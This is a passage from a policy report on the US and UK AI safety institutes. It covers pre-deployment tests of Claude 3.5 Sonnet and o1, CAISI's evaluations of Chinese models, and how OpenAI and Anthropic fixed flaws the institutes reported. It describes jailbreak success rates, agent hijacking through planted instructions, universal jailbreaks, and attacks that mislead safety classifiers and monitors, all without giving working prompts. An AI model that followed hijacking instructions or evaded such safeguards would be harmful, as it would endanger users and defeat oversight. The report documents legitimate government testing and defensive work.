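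The institute could have tried to persuade the company, proposed a shorter delay or dropped the matter, but it had no power to stop the launch. The company released Heron on schedule on 31 March, which NSM-25 did not prohibit.

The president might then have learned from the institute's first yearly report that it had considered a fix necessary and that the company had not made one. That report was due on 21 July, almost four months after the launch. The institute could also have alerted his national security adviser sooner. The memorandum expressly required such feedback on the institute's own early tests, but Heron's result had come from the NSA.

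Section 8 of the White House memorandum left other agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. An agency with authority over a product or its export could therefore have used that authority to act on the NSA's evidence. However, officials did not appear to have models in mind when they discussed export controls in October 2024. When a reporter asked about export controls on the White House call, an official mentioned advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

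The company might still have reconsidered its refusal if it wanted to sell Heron to the government, or feared how refusing would look if someone later used the model to attack a hospital. These pressures could have been strong, but they depended on the company's circumstances and on who knew about the warning. A company with no government contracts could have expected its refusal to stay private.

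### Reactions to the memorandum

Industry groups liked the idea of a single channel. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, supported the institute's designation as the main contact on frontier model safety. It argued that this job belonged in the federal government and that the institute needed the "necessary resources and authorities" to do it, but did not specify which authorities. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) reported that ITI, which represents technology companies, also praised the institute's prominent role. Companies had little to lose, since the arrangement promised them fewer government contacts and imposed no new obligations.

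Support also came from people who were generally wary of regulation. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) counted the institute's testing role among the strongest parts of the memorandum. He also described American regulators, especially antitrust officials, as one of the biggest threats to US leadership in AI. An institute that tested models but could not regulate them was consistent with this view.

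R Street's *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, a first reaction from a think tank that favours limited government, was more sceptical. It noted that the institute might now determine whether models could harm public safety, and urged readers to watch the institute's larger role in national security carefully. It was particularly concerned about the Commerce Department's involvement. The concern had some basis, because (e)(iv) let a young technical office judge whether a model could harm public safety but gave it no criteria for doing so. However, the clause gave other agencies the same power, and a determination carried no penalty.

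R Street was more favorable in a later piece, *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, which listed among several measures that would make AI more secure the institute's role as the "primary conduit" for recommendations.

Other critics wanted the government to have more power over developers. In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, welcomed the support for the US institute. It also called on the government to move from voluntary commitments "toward compulsory requirements for safe AI". On the White House call, a reporter had asked whether the administration wanted to turn the companies' promises into law. An official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was mainly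 about the government's commitments on its own use of AI.

Paragraph (e)(iv) attracted little attention. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a detailed guide from another Washington think tank, listed the institute's main tasks without mentioning the paragraph. The CNAS experts commented on the provisions around it but not on the paragraph itself. One likely reason is that it required no action until an agency found a dangerous model.

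Several experts objected to the secrecy of the arrangements. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, told Just Security, a website on national security law, that the memorandum appeared to provide for no external oversight. Agencies would send reports to the president or his national security adviser but did not have to tell Congress anything. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complained on the same site that the work would take place "almost entirely behind closed doors". Both were mainly discussing the government's own use of AI, but Deeks's point about Congress also applies to the institute's reports on developers' models.

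General coverage of NSM-25 mentions no determination under paragraph (e)(iv) and no yearly report from the institute to the president. Either may still have existed, since officials could have warned a company or reported to the president without making it public.

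## November 2024 to January 2025: the first joint tests before release

NSM-25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, directed the US institute to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. The institute and its British counterpart had already tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. They published their findings on 19 November. On 18 December they published a second report, on o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December.

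The British institute had tested the previous version of Sonnet in June 2024, but the two institutes had not shared results of parallel tests before, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). For the joint work, each institute ran its own tests and discussed its methods and results with the other. For both Sonnet and o1, they gave the developer their initial findings before release. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the scores now matter mainly as a record of how the institutes worked.

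### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said they had access to Sonnet for "a limited period" but did not give the number of days. Staff first ran practice tests and corrected prompts and software that were holding the model back, then ran the full set and wrote up the results. The US institute also had a helpful-only version of Sonnet, which it used to grade answers to harmful requests because an ordinary model might have refused to grade them. The institutes did not say whether they also used this version in the capability tests.

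The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, the institutes ran many of the same tests on the June version of Sonnet and on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

In the hacking tests, Sonnet had ten attempts to find each hidden "flag", and one success was enough. The British institute used 47 tasks, which experts had rated by the skill required. Sonnet solved 90% of those suited to a technical person with little security knowledge, but only 36% of those suited to an apprentice with one to three years' experience. Staff then helped it with some of the tasks it had failed. In one apprentice-level task, they gave Sonnet the correct strategy and part of the code, but it still could not write a working attack.

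In biology, the US institute compared Sonnet with PhD-level experts on multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. Sonnet did much worse than the experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it had software tools for handling the sequences. The questions concerned ordinary research and did not test knowledge of biological weapons. The British institute also assessed Sonnet's biological capabilities but did not publish its findings.

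The safeguard results were the most worrying. In the American test, 98% of answers to harmful requests received the lowest helpfulness score without a jailbreak. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half the answers scored four or five out of five. The British institute reused a jailbreak it had developed against the June version. This jailbreak succeeded on 78% of one set of harmful requests at the first attempt, and on 98% within five attempts. It hardly changed Sonnet's accuracy on difficult science questions, so an attacker using it would have lost little of the model's ability.

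The British institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers. Both institutes said that other public AI systems had similar weaknesses.

A jailbreak designed for the June model still worked in October, but it is unclear whether Anthropic had known about it. If the British institute had reported the method after its June test, Anthropic had apparently failed to fix the flaw; otherwise, Anthropic had less chance to fix it. Another known attack's success rate within twenty attempts fell from 53% to 19%. That might reflect a deliberate fix, but the institute called this result exploratory.

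*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reported "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and safeguard results. This is a fair reading of the safeguard tests, but in biology Sonnet beat the experts on only one of five sets of questions, and the US institute wanted laboratory studies before drawing conclusions about real-world harm.

### OpenAI's o1

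For the second test, the institutes had access to an early version of o1, again for a limited period. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that this version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version and had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their own software to help the model recover from errors and ran the full set of tests twice.

The institutes tested o1's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not the strength of its safeguards, and they did not say why. Tests of unfinished safeguards would have revealed little about the public version anyway. The institutes compared o1 with the same models as before, plus the upgraded Sonnet.

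The US institute got help from other government agencies for this test. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

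NIST described o1's performance as largely "on par with the reference models", apart from some additional ability in cryptography. In the American hacking test, o1 solved 18 of 40 challenges, including every one that any comparison model had solved and three cryptography puzzles that none had. In the British test, o1 did slightly worse than the upgraded Sonnet.

The British institute found that o1-preview, the earlier model, could warn a user that a hacking technique might set off security alarms and advise on how to avoid them. The institute thought o1 could probably do the same.

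The biology results depended heavily on how the US institute asked its questions. With one attempt at each question, o1 did worse than the experts on cloning, but it matched them when the institute used the model's most frequent answer from twenty attempts. Scores generally fell when testers removed the multiple-choice options from some of the questions about DNA and proteins, which suggests that the models gained some points by ruling out wrong answers. The institute remained uncertain about what these abilities meant for real-world risk.

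The table gives the main capability scores from both reports. "Best comparison" means the highest score among the other models in the same test.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
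| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning test, a score of 0% meant no improvement on a basic solution and 100% meant matching the best human result. The technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. The table uses 36%, as does NIST's online summary.

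### No verdict and no published recommendations

Neither report concluded that a model was safe or unsafe, or that it met a threshold of harm. Both carried a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes called their findings preliminary and said that judging the size and likelihood of a risk would require evidence they had not collected.

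The reports also contain no recommendations to the developers. The section on each set of tests ends with suggestions for improving the institutes' own methods in future work, such as harder tasks and better comparisons with human performance. Even after breaking Sonnet's safeguards, the institutes did not publicly propose that Anthropic strengthen them or delay the launch.

The institutes may have recommended a fix privately. The August agreements provided for feedback on possible safety improvements, and the institutes had reason not to publish instructions for a working jailbreak. But they could have disclosed, without describing the attack, that they had recommended a fix.

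The reports do not record any changes Anthropic or OpenAI made in response to the findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* referred to "the version of the safeguards" that the institutes had tested, so Anthropic may have improved them before launch. The institutes did not report a retest or say how many days before the release they had shared their findings. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed the flaws, decided against it, or ran out of time.

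OpenAI published even less about the government tests. Its *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's account of the model's safety testing, says that both institutes evaluated a version of o1 but does not include the results. The institutes published their report thirteen days later, so anyone deciding on release day whether to use o1 had to do so without the government findings.

### What a short test can support

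Testers repeatedly obtained harmful answers from Sonnet, which was strong evidence that the safeguards they tested were unreliable, however little time the testers had. When Sonnet failed a task, that was much weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, because the institutes expected the public to discover techniques that they had missed.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of the model. The institutes used simple agent software and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. When the British institute fixed faults in its tools during the Sonnet test, the scores rose. It acknowledged that it had too little time to estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. The tests were also too easy to measure ability at the level of the strongest attackers, since none of the British tasks required the skills of a state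 hacking team.

The o1 tests were also limited because the institutes tested an early version, not the finished product. Its missing safeguards may have helped the testers, as a helpful-only version would, but its faults with tools probably hid some of o1's ability. In one British test, models had to notice when a software tool was giving wrong results. The early version of o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 73% for o1-preview. o1 may have been worse than o1-preview at this task, but a fault in the test version seems at least as likely an explanation. The institutes made no claims about other versions of o1.

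Small differences between models were often no more than noise. In the first report, Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% on apprentice-level tasks amounted to five tasks out of fourteen against four. In the American hacking test of o1, each main score had a standard error of about eight percentage points. (The standard error estimates how far a score might typically shift if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks.)

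The two reports also gave different scores for the upgraded Sonnet, though Anthropic had not changed the model between them. Its apprentice-level score rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, while its score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes had changed the details of their tests, and some chance variation was likely.

Comparing a new model with existing ones helps officials judge its risk. People had used GPT-4o and the June version of Sonnet for months, so officials had some idea of the harm those models caused in practice. A new model that can do little more than those two probably adds little risk.

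But small increases can accumulate. Suppose each version of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, breaks into one more simulated hospital network than the last. In a test of ten networks, a difference of one is within the margin of error, so testers could describe every version as on par with its predecessor. After five updates, Heron would break into five more networks than the first version did. To notice this, officials would need a fixed threshold or an old model kept as a permanent baseline. The institutes did not name a level of performance that would have counted as dangerous for either Sonnet or o1.

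### Thresholds in NIST's draft guidance

The US institute was meanwhile drafting guidance to help developers choose such a level. Executive Order 14110 had called for guidelines on managing the risks of powerful models, and in July 2024 the institute released a first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1. The draft guidance was voluntary and covered deliberate misuse, such as using a model to carry out cyberattacks or help make weapons.

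The draft's method for setting thresholds had several steps:

1. The developer lists "threat profiles". Each one names a type of attacker, the harmful task they might attempt, and the capabilities that would help them.
2. For each profile, the developer estimates how much harm a successful attack would do and how much the model would add to the tools the attacker already has.
3. Before building the model, the developer predicts its capabilities by comparing it with similar models.
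4. The developer sets a level of risk that it considers unacceptable for each profile, taking into account whether the model makes the attack cheaper, larger or available to more people.

Heron's developer might start by considering a criminal gang that has no expert hackers and wants to extort money from hospitals. The developer could then decide that Heron would be too dangerous if it let such a gang take over a typical hospital network without expert help. Heron's score of six networks out of ten would then be evidence about a specific danger, which is more useful than knowing only that an earlier version scored five.

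As under the Seoul commitments, however, the developer would set this threshold itself. The draft advised developers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and to revise their thresholds as circumstances changed, including when they expected greater benefits. A developer could therefore raise its threshold just as a valuable model was about to exceed it. The draft suggested documenting the thresholds and sharing them with the public or selected parties, which would at least make such a change easier to notice.

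The developer was also responsible for checking its own measures to reduce misuse. The draft called on companies to measure the risk of misuse, make sure they had managed it before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. It also asked them to plan their safeguards in advance, with goals and a timetable, and to be ready to change their release plans if the risk became unacceptable before the safeguards were adequate. An outside evaluator could use the company's documentation to check this work.

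SIIA, the software trade association that had supported the institute's role in NSM-25, objected that the first draft overestimated how well misuse risk could be measured. It wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The joint tests support SIIA's point about measurement, since even the institutes could not say how biology scores related to danger.

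In January 2025 the institute released a second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It moved closer to SIIA's position by acknowledging that companies might not fully achieve some objectives with existing science. It also warned that safeguards were often "brittle" and that few techniques could check whether they would work under real conditions. New appendices applied the guidance to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological misuse. The draft still left companies to meet the objectives in a manner "they deem appropriate and proportionate".

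Both drafts used "public safety" as shorthand for security, economic security, and public health or safety. This is broader than the phrase's natural meaning in NSM-25. If the institute's staff had applied the broader meaning to the memorandum's clause on significant harm, a model that enabled large-scale theft of trade secrets might have qualified.

NIST (2025) published the second draft on 15 January and invited comments until 15 March. The draft cited NSM-25 as well as Biden's earlier order. Trump revoked the order five days after publication, but NSM-25 still required the institute to issue guidance of this kind by 22 April.

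NIST appears never to have finalised the document. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records the consultations on the two drafts in *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*. In a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) still called the guide a draft and described it as an active initiative as of August 2025.

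## 2025: new names, new mandates and public findings on Chinese models

In the first half of 2025, ministers in London and Washington dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Neither institute had a statute of its own, so a minister could change its priorities by announcing new ones.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

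The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a new partner, the defence ministry's science laboratory. The government gave no staff numbers. In the same press release, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. A different unit negotiated the agreement, but the government now hoped to benefit from the products of a company whose models its institute tested.

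Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. The published tests mostly support these claims. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had covered biology, hacking, software and safeguards, but not bias.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave the same reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. According to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he argued that the government's plans for AI-driven growth depended on mitigating the risks. The research group AI Now (2025) was uneasy about the defence partnership, because frontier models have security weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security.

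### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American announcement followed on 3 June 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute had issued only voluntary guidance.

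The next day, Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also wanted CAISI to keep commercial systems secure to national standards. In a later article, Carvao described the new name as a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw more continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as the "core mission under a new name".

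The tasks Lutnick set give some support to both readings. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, the unclassified tests and the work on guidelines, and it stayed within NIST, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also reported. But it also had to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick gave no staffing figures. A director who took over in April 2026 resigned after three months, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

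NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which it set up alongside the institute in 2024, changed more slowly. The consortium grew to about 280 members, and NIST removed "Safety" from its name only in May 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. One of the consortium's six new groups still covers bias.

### The point-of-contact role in 2024 and 2025

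In October 2024, NSM-25 made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact for developers. After the change of president, Lutnick gave CAISI almost the same role, as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government".

Biden had tied the contact to voluntary tests before and after release, whereas Lutnick tied it to testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" and did not specify when to test. He wanted CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The 2024 list had also included systems that act on their own and, where appropriate, harms to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. "Such as" left room for other subjects, but "demonstrable" probably made it harder to justify tests for dangers nobody had yet observed.

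Lutnick also did not repeat the institute's duty to warn developers about dangerous models, which remained in NSM-25 until June 2026. For a year, CAISI's role came from both a presidential memorandum from one administration and a cabinet secretary's announcement from the next. When NIST announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it named only Lutnick as the source of the role. NIST kept the sentence almost word for word on the centre's page in late 2026, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the role continued after the memorandum ended.

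### What the AI Action Plan added

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. CAISI had to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. It also had to assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and possible security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

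Lutnick had already assigned most of this work in June, and the main addition was an instruction to publish the findings. CAISI's agreements with American developers did not require it to publish what it found in their models, so from then on it had a clearer instruction to publicise flaws in Chinese models than in American ones.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It covered R1, a revised version called R1-0528, and V3.1, all from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They ran 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies.

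DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI did so on computers it controlled, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, so the results describe the models rather than DeepSeek's online service.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, but the margins varied widely. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 74% and V3.1 solved 40%. In software engineering, the top American scores were 63% to 67%, compared with 55% for V3.1. Scores on science and general knowledge were close.

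The security gap was larger. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or other material that an agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running the leading American models. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reported that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and GPT-5 in none. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

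Two of the headline claims were weaker. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, but the underlying rates were low. TechRepublic reported that V3.1 echoed them in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. NIST also announced that DeepSeek cost more to use, but Cybernews pointed out that this claim rested on comparing the large V3.1 with a single small model, GPT-5-mini. CAISI defended the choice because the two performed at a similar level. That comparison is reasonable for a buyer who cares about results, but it does not show that American models are generally cheaper.

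### Later evaluations

By October 2026, CAISI had published findings on five more Chinese models, one of them jointly with the British institute. In late November, GLM-5.3 was the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI's work.

| Model and developer | Published | Estimated capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at release; below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks | No results published |
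| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the US frontier | No results published |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about 6 months earlier | Mixed |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI (with the UK institute) | July 2026 | Hacking only: above GLM-5.2, well below the best US models | Did not prevent attempts at cyberattacks |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | By October 2026 | Hacking: about 4 months behind | Not covered in press accounts |

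In its evaluation of Kimi K2, which few people had downloaded, CAISI found that the model's political censorship depended on language. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method from school testing to combine results from different benchmarks. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

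pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. CAISI estimated both values from the results and rescaled them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplied the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means roughly fourteen times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

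An average like this hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro matched the leading models in competition mathematics but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. It was also cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, the opposite of the 2025 finding on cost.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable on security than the DeepSeek report. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused.

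Kimi K3 came closest to being tested before release. Moonshot AI put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so the institutes claimed only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems. They did not publicly ask Moonshot to delay releasing the weights or change anything.

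### Testing without the developer

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any questions to Z.ai. The company therefore could not log the tests, withdraw access or set a deadline.

Staff still had to show that they had set up the model properly without the developer's help. They followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced some of its published scores. They did not remove the refusals Z.ai had trained into the model, although others with the weights can do so. CAISI therefore warned that its safeguard results measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

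Once the weights are public, the developer can improve only the next version, so private feedback loses most of its purpose and there is no launch date to negotiate. The findings are useful mainly to people deciding whether and how to use the model. A company that reads the hijacking results might choose another model, add its own filters, or deny an agent access to passwords and email. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the federal government buys AI for its USAi service.

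These reports are findings in the sense used here, not determinations. CAISI announced the first three evaluations (DeepSeek in 2025, Kimi K2 and V4 Pro) while NSM-25 was still in force, but did not mention a determination of significant harm to public safety in any of the announcements.

A Chinese developer can still act on a risk before it publishes the weights. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment after the weights were out, so that report cannot have prompted the delay. The extra work during the delay did not solve the problem. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that the security firm Irregular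 saw no refusals in its offensive tests, and that Anthropic bypassed the safeguards with fairly simple techniques.

### Safety testing and trade rivalry

Lutnick used the first DeepSeek report to promote American products, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". The consultancy Winsome Marketing argued on its blog that the Action Plan's assignment presupposed the conclusion, but accepted that the security flaws appeared genuine.

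The measurements stand up to this criticism fairly well. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it has published findings that would not help sell American models, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI, which did not have the same mandate, reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2, putting it four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. It found that the gap had narrowed from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Private estimates also show a lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Mozilla estimate of three to six months for open-weight models in September 2026, and an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5.

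Not every test produces this ranking. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security had models look for 14 planted flaws in each of several web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The models worked inside A Security's own system on a narrower task than CAISI's, so the result does not refute the estimated lag, but it suggests that an older or weaker model may be good enough for some attacks.

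CAISI's comparisons also leave out part of the practical risk. In the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, which members of the public can't do. The gap between what an ordinary attacker can get from a Chinese model and from an American one may therefore be smaller than the reported capability gap.

Officials can draw their own conclusions from a measured lag. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argued that American policymakers still fear China is catching up even though evaluations consistently put Chinese models months behind. She wrote that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

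CAISI's choice of which results to publish is harder to defend than its tests. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. NIST's list of publications appears to contain no separate evaluation of an American model after the o1 report of December 2024. CAISI's reports on Chinese models include American models as comparisons, and the American models usually do better. Confidentiality explains much of the difference, since companies would be less willing to share unreleased models if CAISI published every flaw. But a buyer can read a detailed account of GLM-5.2's weaknesses and has no equivalent from CAISI for the American product it might buy instead.

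## 2025: how developers fixed flaws that the institutes reported

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their cooperation with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, making public some of what CAISI had told American developers in private. Their accounts are the fullest public evidence of developers fixing flaws that an institute had found. The institutes' own 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 recorded no fixes.

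### Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, carries out tasks on a remote computer. It can browse the web, run code and use websites the user has logged into, so an attacker who took control of it could act in the user's name.

Early access to the product helped CAISI's staff understand its design. After its release, they attacked the public version and found two new vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have controlled the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonated the user on other websites.

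CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. Its staff then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a type of attack they also tried on DeepSeek's models, and the combination worked about half the time. The team included specialists in conventional computer security and in AI agents, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

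CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI did not say whether CAISI repeated the attack afterwards, or whether anyone else had exploited the flaws while the product was available.

### Repeated tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards

The British institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. In May 2025 it began testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons.

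OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models had already come close to that threshold. OpenAI was applying its own threshold, as the Seoul commitments had envisaged, and the decision led it to add safeguards. One program checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a second model, the monitor, judged whether an answer was too dangerous to show. On a set of difficult examples, the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content.

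The British testers could read the monitor's written reasoning, which helped them work out why an attack had failed. An ordinary attacker sees only that the system has blocked an answer. OpenAI also gave the testers its internal policy on biological misuse, prototypes of new safeguards and helpful-only models. It switched off individual protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

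The testers began with an older model, o3. Over four rounds, they attacked the safeguards and OpenAI repaired them. They found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported at the product's launch that it had patched all seven and would send the updated system back for further tests.

By September the institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which may include the seven jailbreaks. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained parts of its classifiers. It also fixed configuration errors, found by the testers, that let harmful material pass without any check. OpenAI did not say how many of the reports led to a fix.

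OpenAI reported that the British institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

### The redesign of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the programs it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested these with models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued to find weaknesses afterwards.

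Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists kinds of access similar to those OpenAI gave. Testers received models with protection ranging from none to the full set of safeguards, which let them develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. Anthropic also shared its safeguard designs, a record of known vulnerabilities, and details of which requests it prohibited. Testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they knew whether a change had brought an attack closer to success.

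Some attacks misled the classifiers with hidden instructions, and others disguised harmful material so that the classifiers did not recognise it. The testers also built software that improved attacks automatically, which they used to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

Anthropic patched some of these flaws individually. But one universal jailbreak revealed a weakness in the design of its safeguards, so the company restructured them to address the whole class of attack. This was probably the most demanding change that either company described. Anthropic did not say how long it took, what it cost, or how well the new design performed when the institutes tested it. When it published the post, the company was still using the automatically developed jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

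### The cycle of report, fix and retest

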